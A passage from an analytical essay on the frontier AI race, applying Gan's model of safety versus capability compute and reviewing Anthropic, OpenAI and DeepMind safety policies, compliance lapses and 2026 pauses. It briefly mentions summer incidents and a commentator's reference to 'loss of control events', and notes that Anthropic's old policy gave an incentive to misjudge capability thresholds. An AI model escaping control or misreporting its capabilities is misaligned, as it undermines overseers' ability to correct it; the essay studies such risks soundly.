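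These figures depend on Gan's odd assumption that compute used to serve customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff. A lab with 25 percent of its compute in safety and 75 percent in research has none left for customers, and it accepts this only because of that assumption. A real lab has to keep its customers, so it couldn't speed up this much. Gan also has to impose the safety share, because under the same assumption a lab free to choose would move all its customer compute into safety, which real labs plainly don't do. The row for 10 percent is more believable because its labs still have customers. Those labs also undo about a quarter of the gain.

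Better safety research can slow a race as well as speed it up. If safety research were a quarter less productive than in Gan's baseline, labs would put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, because they would learn too little from waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes firms more willing to pace.

Economists have argued about a similar effect in road safety since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of mandatory safety features by driving less carefully. He found fewer deaths among people in cars but more among pedestrians. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws saved lives, with little sign that drivers took more risks. Gan's figure of a quarter falls between these results, but it comes from a calibration, and nobody has measured the effect in AI labs.

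A lab's safety work is most likely to speed it up when the lab uses a new safeguard to justify a release. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its policy therefore required stronger protections, which it had already built, and it released the model with them. That was probably better than releasing the model without them, but Anthropic would have had to hold the model back if it hadn't had those protections.

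### When one lab holds back

A lab could go beyond its policy and slow down alone. Gan calculates what would happen if one of three labs did this and the other two adjusted their speed in response. The chances of winning shown in the next table follow from Gan's formula for the contest.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if every lab did the same |
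|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that cuts its research to 10 percent loses over 40 percent of its chance of winning and lowers the risk by seven points. If all three labs made the same cut, the risk would fall by 23 points and no lab would fall behind the others. A lab that nearly halts loses almost all of its chance of winning, and most of the drop in risk comes from removing its own contribution. The risk would fall to about 61 percent even if its rivals kept their old speed, so their response lowers it by only about four more points.

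When one of three labs drops out, the other two don't always slow down. Each one's chance of winning rises from a third to about a half, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and becomes more careful. But the contest is also closer, so a small head start changes its chance of winning by more. The extra caution matters more if the prize is large compared with *B*, the value that every surviving lab keeps.

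Gan finds that when one of *N* labs makes a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B* and speed up if it is less. The threshold is zero for two labs, 3*B* for three and 8*B* for four. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly 3*B*, so rivals don't respond to a small cut. With four labs and the same prize, rivals would speed up if they had spare compute. Larger cuts are more likely to slow rivals. If one of three labs nearly halts, the same formula implies that the others slow down as long as the prize is more than *B*.

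In the RSP, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." In Gan's table, restraint by one lab always lowers the risk, though not by much. Anthropic's argument depends on something Gan leaves out, such as rivals who are more careless than the lab that pauses, or safety research that only a lab at the frontier can do. Both are plausible. But a lab that believes its rivals are more careless also has an excuse to keep racing, and its rivals may believe the same about it.

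### What labs promise about their competitors

Several labs account for this problem in their policies. In an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

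OpenAI's conditions prevent it from quietly using a rival as an excuse to lower its safeguards. But safeguards that are "more protective" than the rival's could be only slightly more protective. If every careful lab had the same clause and one careless lab released a dangerous model, the careful labs could all lower their safeguards to just above the careless lab's. The requirement about overall risk might prevent that, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the requirement.

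Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It could therefore hold off on the safeguards even if no rival had released anything.

Anthropic's current policy has separate commitments for different situations. Most concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

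| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it still has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures | Yes |
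| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific commitment | No, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic therefore firmly promises to delay only if it is clearly winning the race or if everyone in the race is careful. That leaves out a close race with a careless rival, which is when a lab is most tempted to cut corners. This case is also the most likely, because today's labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

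The promise to match careful competitors is still useful, because this kind of promise helps in an assurance game. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive lab may keep the promise from taking effect. The promise also concerns safeguards, so if every lab had excellent safeguards and doubled its speed, no lab would have to slow down.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

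Before 2026, Anthropic's policy sounded much firmer. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund list the main changes:

- Anthropic dropped the promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.
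- Security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models became a recommendation for the whole industry.
- Anthropic no longer promises a full case for safety once AI can do the work of an entry-level researcher. The next threshold for automated research is now much higher.
- It added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it doesn't consider binding.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Its promise to pause had also never been absolute. The 2023 version made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy used to start from strong safeguards, which it might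 weaken if others were careless, and now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason for revising its policy was that the total risk depends on every developer. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." Another reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant a costly delay, Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult."

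Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't follow. That is reasonable, but even a doubtful promise had some value. Breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic, and pausing would have shown everyone that the company thought the danger was serious. Reporting that the risk is too high and then carrying on would attract less attention. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

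A lab can also change the definition of a threshold as its models approach it. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed just because AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The overall rate of progress also has to rise. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate is some evidence that this hasn't begun. METR found in November that Anthropic's own pace had doubled, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition. But the definition uses a different baseline, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on December 2.

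### How well labs keep their promises

OpenAI has significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to reports cited by The Decoder. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but sometimes only days for newer models. OpenAI was automating more of its tests at the time, so fewer days didn't necessarily mean fewer tests. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

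Safety documents have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, which summarizes the safety tests, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but that matters little for safety if anyone can use the model.

Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their own safety policies, and the study by Wang and colleagues covered promises to the White House instead. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several shortfalls. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In response to the missed deadline, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. Anthropic deserves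 some credit for publishing the shortfalls, but its response also shows that a lab can deal with a missed commitment by loosening it.

Anthropic made another such change on May 14, 2025, when it narrowed the security standard for its stronger protections to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It released Claude Opus 4 under that standard eight days later. The company argued that insiders capable of stealing a model were too few to change the risk much. Even if that is right, a standard is less reassuring when a lab revises it just before having to meet it.

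Shorter reviews and late documents suggest that competition affects safety work as well as speed. But they don't show that labs ignore their policies altogether. Most of the lapses are missed deadlines or less thorough work, which can happen while a lab keeps its safeguards in place.

### Releases after the September calls to slow down

The labs kept releasing models after Amodei's September essay, even though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had endorsed it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available by late October. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month. Meta, whose leader was not among the endorsers, had introduced Muse Wonder on October 12.

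These releases are weak evidence about whether the labs were sincere, even though they look hypocritical. A lab starts training a model months before releasing it, so the models released in October and November mostly reflect decisions made before the essay. If the labs had slowed down in September, outsiders would probably see the effect only in 2027.

The labs had also called for slowing down together, not alone. A lab that sincerely wants a joint slowdown will keep releasing models until it gets one, and so will a lab that only wants good publicity, so we can't tell them apart by their releases. Both kinds of lab also face pressure from investors. AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

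A lab reveals more when it slows down alone. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

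Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay. This makes it better evidence of good faith than a pause to fix an urgent problem. But in Gan's model, arriving six weeks late lowers a lab's chance of winning only from 33 to 31 percent. The delay also makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, and these two effects nearly cancel because a racing lab has already chosen its best speed. A lab could therefore be willing to take a short delay but not a long one.

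Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was pausing the release of its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, so it was in a good position to wait. Companies can also have selfish motives for holding a model back. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that when Anthropic and OpenAI did so over the summer, cynics could suspect them of trying to shut out challengers, save money before going public, or hide a shortage of chips.

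The delay still counts in Anthropic's favor, because it came before any rival had promised to do the same. It would count for more if it lasted longer, or if Anthropic repeated it after losing customers to a competitor.

### The case that commitments work

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to models that labs restricted or delayed. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public but let selected partners use it to find security flaws. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training and asked METR to review what had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement for the pauses. Roon, a popular commentator, asked the labs to pause next time "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." Anthropic's delay in November fits that request.

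These examples show that labs can hold back during a race, but not that written policies made them do it. The incidents might have forced the summer pauses anyway, and nothing in Anthropic's competitor commitments clearly required the November delay. The protections on Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that a written policy can affect what a lab does. Anthropic's policy had specified them in advance, and the company applied them because its tests could no longer rule out the danger.

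Public goals may also get safety work done sooner. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. It was only moderately confident it would succeed. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached the goal in October with an automated system, though it chose the goal and judged the result itself.

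Good practice can also spread between labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top." Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but public events support the idea. Anthropic was the first to publish a frontier safety policy, and others followed. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September, and OpenAI had agreements with four organizations by November.

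Williams and Freund write that companies' policies also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they can now be penalized for breaking some of their promises. That makes the promises more credible, though it may also encourage companies to promise less.

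Mowshowitz objects that by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to run both races. Gan's model gives a rough idea of the added risk. With two racing labs, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, and a third raises it to 75 percent. To bring it back to about 53 percent, the third lab would have to persuade all three to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent. If each lab also carries a fixed danger of its own, the figure for two labs is about 56 percent, so the comparison changes little.

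A careful lab might do better than this by finding safety methods that rivals adopt with little effort or expense, or by winning support for a law that binds everyone. It might also do some of this without being in front. Amodei acknowledges that a company that isn't leading can still push others toward better practices, though less powerfully, so a lab that slipped to second place would lose only some of its influence.
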